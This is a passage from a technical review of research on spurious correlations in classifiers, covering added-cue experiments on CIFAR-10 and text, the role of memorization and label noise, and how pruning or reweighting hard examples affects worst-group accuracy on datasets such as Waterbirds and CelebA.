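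The same test on text used a language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The cue was the word "never", added to the end of 100 examples labeled as contradictions. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy on test examples from the other two classes with the same word added.

| Training examples with the cue | CIFAR-10 test images misled | Text, worst-group accuracy |
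|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.4% |
| 100 easiest | Almost none | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest | Nearly all | 1.0% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with easy core features do not contribute to reliance on a cue. But in their text experiment, the 100 easiest examples still reduced accuracy by 12 points, though they had far less effect than the hardest ones.

The networks trained with the line on easy images learned it at first. Within the first few epochs, they misclassified many of the test images with the line, and they kept doing so through much of the first half of training. In the second half, these errors nearly disappeared. In the networks trained with the line on the hardest images, the errors stayed high or increased.

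This fits the logistic model. Early in training, even easy images push the network to rely on the cue, but this effect fades once the network can classify them by their content, while the hardest images continue to push it toward the cue. The learning rate may also have affected the timing, because it dropped to a tenth of its value at epoch 80 of 160. The experiment does not separate the effect of that drop from the effect of having learned the core features.

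Mulchandani and Kim also put the line on groups of 100 images across the ranking, from easiest to hardest. The share of test images on which the line misled the network rose faster than linearly with rank, with most of the increase among the hardest groups. However, equal steps in rank are not equal steps in EL2N, and the hardest few groups may be much harder than the ones just before them, so the effect of the line may not grow disproportionately with difficulty.

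The number of errors also does not rise in proportion to the cue weight. If the core margins of the other class follow a bell curve around 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the model misclassifies 2% of that class's images at a cue weight of 2, 16% at a weight of 3, and 50% at a weight of 4.

The line comes from an earlier test in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), which added lines in ten color patterns to CIFAR-10, one pattern per class. When the matching pattern was ten times as common as the other nine together, the network became less robust to changes in the lines. The network was not completely robust even in a control dataset without this imbalance, which the paper suggests may point to other causes.

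### Difficulty with and without the cue

In the line experiments, EL2N measured how hard each image was before the line was there. Real datasets rarely allow this, because the cue is already in the images. Fazla and Hashemi show that a strong cue can then determine most of the score. In their theoretical model, α is the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label, and βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. The cue dominates early training if

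βₛ (2α − 1) > β_c.

In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background dominates if it is more than 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If α were 0.6, the background would have to be more than five times as strong. When the background dominates, the expected loss for a period early in training is below ln 2 (0.69) for every image whose background agrees with the label and above ln 2 for every other image, however easy or hard the bird is.

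They illustrate this with two Waterbirds pictures whose EL2N scores change greatly when the backgrounds are removed. A common bird on an unusual background can score as harder than an unusual bird on the usual background. The hardest images in such a dataset are therefore mostly not the kind that made networks rely on the line. Mulchandani and Kim argue that within a group of images that all carry the same cue, EL2N still reflects the core feature because the cue hardly varies.

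### Patterns learned from one to three images

A cue can also affect a network's predictions when it appears in only a handful of training images not selected for difficulty. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added patterns to randomly chosen training images of one class in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion, a set of clothing pictures. The patterns included small shapes in a corner and random noise across the whole image. After training, they added the same pattern to the test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

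With the strongest noise pattern, one to three training images were enough to increase this count noticeably on all three datasets, each of which had at least 50,000 training images. Small patterns generally had less effect than noise over the whole picture. This agrees with the formula for the cue's share, because a pattern that changes many pixels has a larger s² and needs fewer images to compete with memorization.

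The images were random, so a set of three has only about a 6% chance of including one from the hardest 2% of its class. A network can therefore learn a pattern without exceptionally hard images. But this measure is more sensitive than the one in the line experiments, because a probability can rise by 10 points without changing the prediction. Accuracy on test images with the pattern fell further only with around 10 to 100 altered training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

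Yang and colleagues also tested natural cues, using photographs labeled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training set, put back a few images of a single class in that setting, and checked whether networks then assigned other objects in the setting to that class. Ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, had a significant effect in five of nine trials. The effect was less consistent than with a fixed pattern, possibly because natural settings vary more.

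Their theory, for a linear model trained with squared error, predicts that reliance on the cue jumps sharply as soon as any images contain it, provided the cue is strong compared with the random variation in the same feature. As the theory suggests, a penalty on large weights and random noise in the inputs both reduced reliance on the patterns, though neither removed it. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient in each training step, did not help without lowering accuracy. Clipping might have worked better if large gradients were the whole explanation, but smaller gradients that continue over more steps can have much the same effect.

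### When memorization protects a cue

Memorization is harmless in the husky example because it replaces reliance on the collar. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization of single images as comparatively benign for similar reasons, and overfitting to spurious features shared by many images as malignant. But memorization can also help preserve a spurious cue if the model memorizes the images that contradict it.

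*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows this with artificial data. Each example has a core feature that always indicates the class and a spurious feature that is five times as strong but agrees with the class 90% of the time. In one version of the data, each example also has its own random features. The model learns the spurious feature first in both versions.

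Without the random features, the model cannot memorize the 10% of examples that are exceptions. It can lower their loss only by giving the core feature more weight, and it then classifies both new typical examples and new exceptions correctly. When the random features are included, the model memorizes the exceptions instead. Its training loss approaches zero, which leaves almost no gradient to increase the core feature's weight, and it misclassifies new exceptions.

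Their theorem for linear models states when this happens. Let m be the number of examples that fit the cue, γ the cue's strength, d the number of random features and σ their size. Apart from some conditions on the size of the dataset and the penalty on weights, the model predicts from the cue alone if γ is much larger than σ√(d/m). Squaring both sides gives

m·γ² ≫ d·σ².

This is the same comparison as in the formula for the cue's share. The left side grows with the number of examples that share the cue, and the right side is the strength of one example's own features.

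Bayat and colleagues estimated higher memorization scores for bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds than for the other images. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) found that a fixed change to the images reversed fully trained networks' predictions far more often for images that conflict with the cue than for images that fit it, as one would expect if the networks had fitted each conflicting image separately.

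Bayat and colleagues then tried to discourage memorization. Their method increases an image's loss if networks that did not train on that image misclassify it. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 66.4% to 88.1% without any information about backgrounds, and the memorization estimates became similar across groups. The method also gives bias-conflicting images more influence, which could improve worst-group accuracy by itself, so this result supports the explanation but does not establish that memorization is the cause.

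### Wrong labels and a cue in the same dataset

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, varied label noise in datasets that also have a spurious feature. In their theoretical analysis, they compare two ways a large linear model can fit every training label. The model can use the core feature and memorize every mislabeled image, or use the spurious feature and memorize every image whose recorded label doesn't match it.

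Take 1,000 images, 95% of them bias-aligned, and flip a share η of the labels at random.

| Wrong labels | Images to memorize with the core feature | Images to memorize with the cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

With 10% noise, the cue fails on 95 mislabeled bias-aligned images and 45 correctly labeled bias-conflicting ones. It fits the other five bias-conflicting images because their labels are wrong, such as a landbird on water labeled "waterbird". In general, with n images and a share γ that are bias-aligned, the difference is

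n (1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

Gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights. The core feature usually requires larger weights than the cue, but memorizing images also increases the weights, so the model favors the core feature only if using it leaves sufficiently fewer images to memorize. Suppose the core feature's extra weight equals the weight needed to memorize 45 images. Without noise, using the core feature leaves 50 fewer images to memorize than using the cue, so the model favors the core feature. With 10% noise, it leaves only 40 fewer, so the model favors the cue. More data increases this difference in memorized images, which favors the core feature.

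A simulation with 1,000 examples and a cue that matched 99% of the labels was consistent with this. Without label noise, the model classified new bias-conflicting examples almost perfectly. As Qiao and Low added wrong labels, its errors rose much faster on these examples than on bias-aligned ones, and its decision boundary tilted toward relying on the cue. On colored handwritten digits, with color as the cue, label noise reduced accuracy much faster under ordinary training than under two methods that penalize memorization.

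The results on photographs are harder to interpret. CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces. Here the model predicts whether the person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy after ordinary training. "Equal groups" means that each combination of class and spurious feature had the same total weight in the loss, and "mixed groups" means that most of the correlation between them remained.

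| Dataset | Correct labels | 10% wrong labels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, equal groups | 86.7% | 61.4% | 25.3 points |
| Waterbirds, mixed groups | 81.5% | 64.6% | 16.9 points |
| CelebA, equal groups | 88.1% | 63.1% | 25.0 points |
| CelebA, mixed groups | 71.7% | 65.4% | 6.3 points |

On both datasets, the drop is smaller where the cue still predicts the label. It should be larger there if the noise did harm mainly by increasing reliance on the cue. One likely reason for the difference is that equal weighting gives the 56 waterbirds on land a quarter of the total loss, so the five or six mislabeled ones among them have a large effect. Qiao and Low also found that methods designed to resist noise did not clearly beat ordinary training on these photographs. They suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less, and that real spurious features may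 be harder to learn than color.

Wrong labels also make it harder to recognize the images that could correct the model. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, compared mislabeled bias-aligned images with correctly labeled bias-conflicting ones. Suppose most 3s are red. A network that relies on color will have a high loss on both a red 3 labeled "7" (mislabeled and bias-aligned) and a green 3 labeled "3" (correctly labeled and bias-conflicting). Training on either image pushes the network away from using color, but only the green 3 helps it learn the right shape, because the red 3 links the shape of a 3 to the label "7".

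In tests on colored digits, 10% of the labels were wrong and only 1% of the images were bias-conflicting. Filters for wrong labels, including the area under the margin, removed nearly all of the roughly 5,000 mislabeled images but also many of the bias-conflicting ones. The table shows accuracy on test digits whose color does not predict the class.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% |
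| Filter by area under the margin | 23.9% |
| DivideMix | 20.5% |
| Learning from Failure (more weight for relatively high losses) | 29.9% |
| Just Train Twice (more weight for misclassified images) | 63.2% |
| DENEB (more weight for uncertain predictions, then a loss that tolerates noise) | 91.8% |

The team's own method, DENEB, first trains a network mainly on correctly labeled bias-aligned images. This network is confident about a red 3 whatever its recorded label and unsure about a green one, so its uncertainty identifies bias-conflicting images without using the labels. The gains on photographs were much smaller, from 54.4% to 62.3% on pictures of human actions and from 71.4% to 75.2% on faces. These experiments show that wrong labels interfere with correcting a model's reliance on a cue. They don't show whether wrong labels increase that reliance, because the training sets at the team's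 two noise levels also had different shares of bias-conflicting images.

### Which causes of difficulty have researchers tested?

The line experiments rank images by difficulty without identifying why they are hard. In the NC State press release *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim called the link to noisy and ambiguous images a "hypothesis". Fewer than 0.5% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, according to the H-CAT benchmark team. If the errors are spread evenly, a class of 5,000 training images has at most about 25 mislabeled images, so at least three quarters of the 100 hardest probably have correct labels. The mislabeled images could still have caused much of the effect, since a network can learn a pattern from far fewer images.

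The theory and simulations support a causal effect of wrong labels, at least when the errors are random. The logistic model also explains why wrong labels could be especially harmful. As a network gets better at recognizing wolves, the core score of a wolf labeled "dog" moves further from its recorded label, and the image's pull on the collar's weight approaches 1. The network can then fit the label only through the cue or by memorization. But this applies only when the cue agrees with the wrong label, as it usually does for the mislabeled landbirds in Waterbirds. When errors are random and the dataset has a strong cue, the cue disagrees with the new label in most mislabeled images, so these images pull the cue's weight down. No experiment on natural photographs has separated these effects.

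Look-alikes should behave differently, because a network can eventually learn what distinguishes a husky from a wolf. They would then push the network toward the cue less, as happened with the easy images in the line experiments, but later. If the network first uses the cue to fit them, little training signal is left for learning the distinction. A large share of the hardest CIFAR-10 images are correctly labeled, so look-alikes plausibly contributed to the result. This is an inference, because none of these studies added a cue to look-alikes alone.

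For ambiguous images, the effect should depend on how the cue relates to the labels people choose. Suppose 100 ambiguous animals wear collars and the model gives each class a probability of 50%, so that each label pulls the model toward its class by 0.5. If 55 animals are labeled "dog" and 45 "wolf", the pulls mostly cancel out, leaving a net pull of 5 toward "dog". If people treat the collar as a hint and label 90 animals "dog", the net pull is 40. Ambiguous images can therefore teach a model to rely on a cue even if each label is defensible.

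Ambiguity and spurious cues occur together in natural images, but there is no such natural evidence that the combination changes what a model learns. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they show the class's spurious features. In some classes, models are less accurate on the images with the strongest cues, apparently because the cue is itself an object with its own class. In classes where accuracy dropped by more than 20 points, 42% of the strong-cue images had several objects listed in their ReaL labels. In a similar comparison, only 8% of the weak-cue images showed several objects.

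Networks often memorize atypical images. If an atypical image contains a cue that agrees with its label, the model might learn less about the cue from that image because it memorizes the image instead. Experiments on memorization mostly use images that are rare because they contradict a cue, so they don't test this case.

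## Does removing hard examples make a model rely less on spurious features?

Removing hard examples can make a model rely much less on a weak spurious feature, but it can increase reliance on a strong one. The CIFAR-10 line experiments are evidence for removing the hard images that contain the feature. But a network learns to ignore the feature from hard images that contradict it, and the two kinds of image can have the same hardness score.

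### Pruning when the cue is weak

Mulchandani and Kim tested pruning on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, with a network that classifies people as male or female. In their setup, 10% of the male training images and none of the female ones show eyeglasses. A network trained without any eyeglasses recognized women who wear them well. Once the training set included the men with eyeglasses, its accuracy on these women fell sharply. (The paper's appendix lists 2,500 male images with eyeglasses and 2,500 without, which would be 50%. The accuracy fell at both 10% and 50%.)

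They ranked the images by EL2N after ten epochs and first pruned only images of men with eyeglasses. Removing the hardest 10% of these greatly improved accuracy on women with eyeglasses, the worst group, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. Removing the easiest 97% did not help at all, because the remaining images, at most 75, were enough to keep the network relying on eyeglasses. This reliance therefore depended much more on which images contained the cue than on how many did.

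Mulchandani and Kim's second test, unlike the first, did not require knowing who wears eyeglasses. They removed the hardest images from each class, taking the same percentage from both. Removing a small percentage again improved accuracy on women with eyeglasses.

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 men, 500 of them with eyeglasses, and eyeglasses are equally common among easy and hard images. The hardest 10% of the men then include about 50 with eyeglasses, roughly the same 50 that targeted pruning would remove. Pruning without knowing which images contain eyeglasses also discards about 450 men without them and, if there are as many women, 500 women. It therefore removes about 20 times as many images as targeted pruning to get rid of roughly the same harmful ones.

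The third test used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong, naturally occurring spurious cues. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) chose classes for which the five internal features that contributed most to a network's prediction were all spurious. When they covered the objects in gray, one pretrained network still predicted the original class more than half the time.

Two of these classes, skis and dog sleds, share a setting of snow, trees, hills and people. Mulchandani and Kim trained on 100 random ski images and on 59 dog sled images that showed little of this setting, so the setting indicated skis. They then counted how many dog sleds the network classified as skis. Removing the hardest 4% to 20% of the training images in each class reduced these errors. The size of the improvement is uncertain. If they tested on ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class,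 each misclassified dog sled adds two percentage points to the error rate.

Mulchandani and Kim did not tune any settings for these pruning tests. This is a practical advantage, because most methods for reducing reliance on spurious features need a validation set with known groups to choose their settings.

### Why the strength of the cue matters

Pruning the hardest images without knowing the cue works only if enough of the images with the cue are among them. Mulchandani and Kim checked whether they are by making two versions of CIFAR-10, each with a cue added to random images of one class. When the cue was much stronger than the core features, almost all the images with the cue ranked in the easier half. When it was only slightly stronger, they were spread evenly from easy to hard. The weaker cue still misled the network on 13.8% of test images, compared with 58.0% for the stronger one.

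In a strong-cue setting, a network's behavior during training reveals which images have the cue. After an epoch or two with a heavy penalty on large weights, the network correctly classifies many images with the cue and misclassifies most images without it. In a weak-cue setting, its accuracy on the two kinds of image is similar. By this test, the backgrounds in Waterbirds are a strong cue, and the eyeglasses in CelebA are a weak one, even when half the men wear them.

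MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs used in the earlier test, falls in between. Words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction in this dataset. The easiest quarter of the training examples contains almost half of those with the cue, and the hardest quarter contains 15%. Someone who doesn't know the cue can't make this comparison, so they may not know which setting they are in.

### Pruning the hardest 5% of Waterbirds

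The Waterbirds training set has 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, which is about 5% of each class (3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds). If these 240 bias-conflicting images are the hardest in their classes, pruning the hardest 5% of each class removes all of them and no other images. Roder and Schweighofer's networks, trained without those 240 images, had a worst-group accuracy of only 33.4%.

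Real rankings are less extreme. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network on Waterbirds for 60 epochs with a heavy penalty on large weights and recorded which training images it misclassified. Their reported percentages imply that it misclassified about 260 images, or 5.4% of the training set.

| Group | Training images | Misclassified (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
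| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 138 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

Pruning the misclassified images would remove about half of the bias-conflicting images, including nearly 90% of the waterbirds on land. More than half of them are waterbirds on water, even though their background matches the label. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds are the rarer class.

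Dharmasiri and colleagues pruned the same dataset more heavily. When they kept the easiest 60% of the images by EL2N, worst-group accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 67.3% for a random 60%. Average accuracy was 94.9%, so a user who checked only the average would have missed most of the damage.

### Pruning with group labels

For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels, which record both the class and the cue of every training image. In Waterbirds, they remove the hardest images only from landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so every bias-conflicting image stays. They also prune until both classes have the same number of images.

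The table gives the reported worst-group accuracy. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) is a method from the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. It uses group labels to minimize the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Training | Group labels for training images? | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 74.8% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 72.6% |
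| Group DRO | Yes | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| Pruning the hardest images with the cue | Yes | 90.9% | 75.9% |

Group DRO did better than pruning on MultiNLI, although Mulchandani and Kim describe their results as state of the art. Pruning was not clearly better on Waterbirds either, where Liu and colleagues list group DRO at 91.4%, using a version with extra adjustments for small groups. Pruning also lowered the weighted average accuracy there from 98.1% to 92.5%.

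The Waterbirds result is also weak evidence that hard images were the problem, because this kind of pruning changes the balance between groups. Suppose it removes half the waterbirds on water and then enough landbirds on land to make the classes equal. The share of waterbirds that appear on land rises from 5% to about 10%, and the share of landbirds on water rises from 5% to about 32%. This should make the background less predictive of the bird type, whichever images are removed from those two groups.

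Two other experiments suggest how much balancing the groups helps by itself. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected 10% of Waterbirds at random, with the groups as equal in size as possible, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%. Fazla and Hashemi used the same rule and got 92.7%. Mulchandani and Kim's 90.9% is between these figures, so most of their method's gain on Waterbirds may come from balancing. This concern does not apply to their CelebA result, because removing easy images with the cue changed the balance far more and did not help.

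### Giving misclassified examples more weight

Liu and colleagues collected the misclassified images in order to emphasize them. Just Train Twice first trains a network for a limited number of epochs, so that it learns the easy cue but does not memorize the exceptions. It then trains a second network on the whole dataset, with extra weight on the set E of examples that the first one misclassified:

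J = λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and λ is the extra weight. For Waterbirds, λ = 100 worked best, which has the same effect as including each misclassified image 100 times. The roughly 260 images in E then have about 85% of the total weight.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA's blond-hair task, where gender is the spurious feature. Average accuracy fell by four points on Waterbirds and by almost eight points on CelebA.

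Just Train Twice needs group labels for a validation set, but not for the training images. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than ordinary training in the main comparison. But the validation set can be small. With 119 labeled images instead of about 1,200, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9%. With half of those 119, it fell to 76.0%.

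To test whether the individual misclassified images matter, Liu and colleagues also replaced each one with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%, so the benefit came mostly from the mix of groups, as with pruning on Waterbirds. The mix also has to include some bias-aligned images. Without the waterbirds on water in E, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, probably because those images make up for the small number of waterbirds overall.

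### When some of the emphasized labels are wrong

A misclassified image may also have the wrong label. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) warns that Just Train Twice amplifies these label errors, and *SelecMix* (2022) notes that mislabeled examples are difficult to tell apart from bias-conflicting ones.

If 1% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong at random, 48 images would be mislabeled. About 46 of these would be bias-aligned images whose background now contradicts the recorded label, so a network that relies on the background would misclassify them. With a weight of 100 each, these 46 images would count for about as much as all the correctly classified images. If 10% of the labels were wrong, there would be about 455 such images, more than the 240 originally bias-conflicting ones.

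Small amounts of noise have caused some related methods to fail. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a test on colored digits with random labels on 1% of the images. Learning from Failure, which trains two networks together and continually adjusts the weights of difficult examples, collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover. The other methods tested worked despite the noise.

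In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran noise tests on AFR, a method similar to Just Train Twice, but not on Just Train Twice itself. AFR retrains only the last layer of a network and gives more weight to images on which the first version of the network had a high loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the researchers flipped a random share of the training labels.

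| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD (corrects labels using neighbors first) | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER (does not use the loss to choose weights) | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, AFR and group DRO are close to the 50% accuracy that guessing would give. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary training, which wrong labels also harm. In Qiao and Low's experiments, 10% wrong labels reduced the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds to between 61% and 65%. AFR's 58.7% is only slightly below that range, so this noise may have cancelled the benefit of the extra weight without making AFR much worse than ordinary training.

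POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, compares the embeddings of correctly labeled validation images from the two bias-conflicting groups with those of training images that have the same recorded class. It then uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one collection of points into another, to calculate a score fᵢ for each training image. The image's weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), so a higher score means a lower weight, and a smaller τ makes the weights less equal.

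A typical waterbird on land got a weight about ten times the average. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" gets a low weight, because its embedding is far from those of real waterbirds on land. This works only if the embedding distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds when the background is the same, and embeddings can reflect the background rather than the bird.

Jo and colleagues also concentrated the label errors in the bias-conflicting groups. When 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds, while KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%. Most neighbors in such a group are also mislabeled, so using them to correct labels makes the labels worse.

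### Ten datasets and five ways to choose images

Most of the results so far come from tests on one or two datasets. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared pruning methods on ten datasets with known spurious features, eight of images and two of text. Three of their five hardness scores came from training: EL2N, forgetting events, and the entropy of a network's predictions. The other two were the distance from an example's embedding to the center of its class and the distance to the nearest center found by clustering without labels.

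For each score, they kept the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median, or a sample from every level of difficulty. As a fifth option, they chose examples at random. They selected equal numbers from each class where possible and kept the number of training steps constant regardless of subset size.

They first tested whether the scores could find bias-conflicting examples. They measured this with average precision, which is high when these examples rank near the top and roughly equals their share of the dataset when the ranking is random. On Waterbirds, forgetting events had an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. EL2N and entropy were clearly better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison.

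Embedding scores did little better than random on the more realistic datasets. On UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars and the cue is another object in the picture, distance to the class center scored 5.2%, against 5.0% for a random ranking. It was more informative on colored digits and Waterbirds. Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that pruning by embedding scores is less likely to strengthen a cue by accident. These scores are also less useful for finding the examples that could weaken it.

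They then measured how strong the cue was in each subset, using the ratio that defines bias-aligning examples. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue is equally common in all classes. For the UrbanCars images with object cues, the ratio was 1.92 in a random 10%, 1.54 in the hardest 10% by EL2N, and 2.0 in the easiest 10%.

A lower ratio did not reliably produce a more robust model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after selection by EL2N.

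| Dataset | 60% kept: random | Hardest | Easiest | 10% kept: random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 78.9 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 73.2 | 26.5 | 40.5 | 68.5 | 29.1 |
| UrbanCars, object cue | 49.2 | 54.4 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| UrbanCars, background cue | 48.8 | 53.6 | 24.4 | 32.4 | 44.4 | 11.2 |
| UrbanCars, both cues | 22.4 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 27.2 | 4.8 |
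| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| NICO, objects in six settings | 42.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 73.3 | 61.1 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 70.2 |
| CivilComments (text) | 72.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 34.8 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 58.0 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 58.4 | 7.7 | 45.6 |

Keeping the hardest 60% of examples beat a random choice on five of the ten datasets. Keeping the hardest 40% and the hardest 10% each did so on six, but keeping the hardest 5% did on only two. On MetaShift, CivilComments and MultiNLI, keeping the hardest 10% led to near-total failure. Average accuracy also fell, to 43% on MetaShift and below 20% on the two text datasets, so these models had failed to learn the task.

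Pruning the hardest 40% of images never beat pruning at random, so removing hard images is a poor default when the cue may be strong. This is consistent with the eyeglasses result, because Mulchandani and Kim got their improvement by pruning far fewer images, with a weak cue.

The CelebA results are an exception at some sizes. Keeping the easiest 40% gave 79.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for a random 40%. But random subsets of 60%, 40%, 10% and 5% gave 73.3%, 58.9%, 75.6% and 47.2%. Size alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, so chance probably has a large effect on this dataset, where blond men make up less than 1% of the training images.

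Dharmasiri and colleagues used group labels to separate difficulty from group balance, building small subsets that had the same number of images from each group but differed in difficulty. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, training on the hardest images from each group gave equal or lower worst-group accuracy than training on random ones. This supports Mulchandani and Kim's view that difficulty matters apart from group balance. But the very hardest images also include mislabeled images and outliers, and a small subset of only hard images is a poor training set even when there is no spurious cue.

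Skipping the hardest 3% of examples and keeping the next hardest reduced some of the failures, for example when 5% of Waterbirds or 10% of MetaShift remained. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping hard examples when the spurious feature is unknown, as long as the subset is large enough that training on it matches the average accuracy of training on a random subset. This check needs no group labels, but it can miss low accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, training on the hardest 60% gave higher average accuracy than training on a random 60%, but accuracy on the worst group was 12 points lower.

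### Separate scores for the cue and the core feature

A single score can't distinguish a difficult bird from an ordinary bird on an unusual background. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem on early loss, described earlier, follows from how fast the margins change. With βₛ and β_c again for the strengths of the cue and the core feature and α for the share of bias-aligning images, the margin of an image starts to change at a rate of

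β_c/2 + βₛ(2α − 1)/2

if the cue agrees with the label, and

β_c/2 − βₛ(2α − 1)/2

if it does not. With α = 0.95, β_c = 1 and βₛ = 2, the rates are 1.4 and −0.4. The loss of a bias-conflicting image therefore rises at first, while the loss of a bias-aligning one falls. This version of the model assumes that every image has equally strong features, and an appendix extends it to features of varying strength.

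To get separate scores, Fazla and Hashemi train two networks. After each epoch, the first one gives every image a weight that shrinks as its loss grows:

λᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss).

An image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Training therefore relies mostly on images that already have a low loss, and the network mainly learns the spurious cue.

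The second network trains on the sum of its own output and the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. Suppose the first network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on water backgrounds and 0.05 on land backgrounds. While the second network's outputs for the two classes are equal, a waterbird on water has a loss of only 0.05, so the second network has little to learn from it. A waterbird on land has a loss of 3.0, which the second network can lower only by using something other than the background. An image's average loss in the first network is its spurious score, and its average loss in the second network is its core score.

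The selection starts with images that have a high spurious score, meaning that the cue is missing or misleading. If there is room for more, it adds images with the cue. For larger subsets, it adds those with the lowest core scores, which leaves out images with a clear cue and a difficult core feature. For small subsets, it samples them across the whole range of core scores to keep some variety.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The networks in every row except the first trained on 10% of the images, or about 480 for Waterbirds.

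| Training images | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars, background cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with classes weighted equally | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest by EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Easiest by EL2N | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Random, equal groups (uses group labels) | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Two-part score | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

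The two-part score did about as well as group balancing or better on every dataset, without using group labels. On Waterbirds, it beat training on the full dataset by almost 11 points, though average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Its advantage over EL2N was clearest on MetaShift and UrbanCars, where keeping the hardest images did worse than keeping random ones.

These figures depend heavily on how the networks were trained. Keeping the hardest 10% of Waterbirds, as ranked by EL2N, gave 88.1% here but 68.5% in Dharmasiri and colleagues' tests. That difference is much larger than the one between the best methods in the table.

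Wrong labels could also be a problem for the two-part score. A landbird on land labeled "waterbird" would have a high loss in the first network, because its background is typical of landbirds. The method would then treat it as an image without the usual cue, and those are the images it selects first.

### A perturbation test after training

Methods that use early mistakes have to stop training the first network at the right time, and choosing that time usually requires group labels. Kumar instead tests a fully trained network. By then the loss no longer separates the groups, but memorized predictions are more fragile than the rest.

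The test blurs each training image by a fixed amount, which removes fine detail but leaves colors and large shapes, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, it flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the groups whose background matches the bird are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting (the background didn't match the bird).

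Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network, sampling equally often from all four sets. This raised the share of waterbirds on land in training from 1.2% to about 13%, even with the many false alarms. Worst-group accuracy increased from 57.3% to 80.8%, while balancing with the true groups gave 85.8%.

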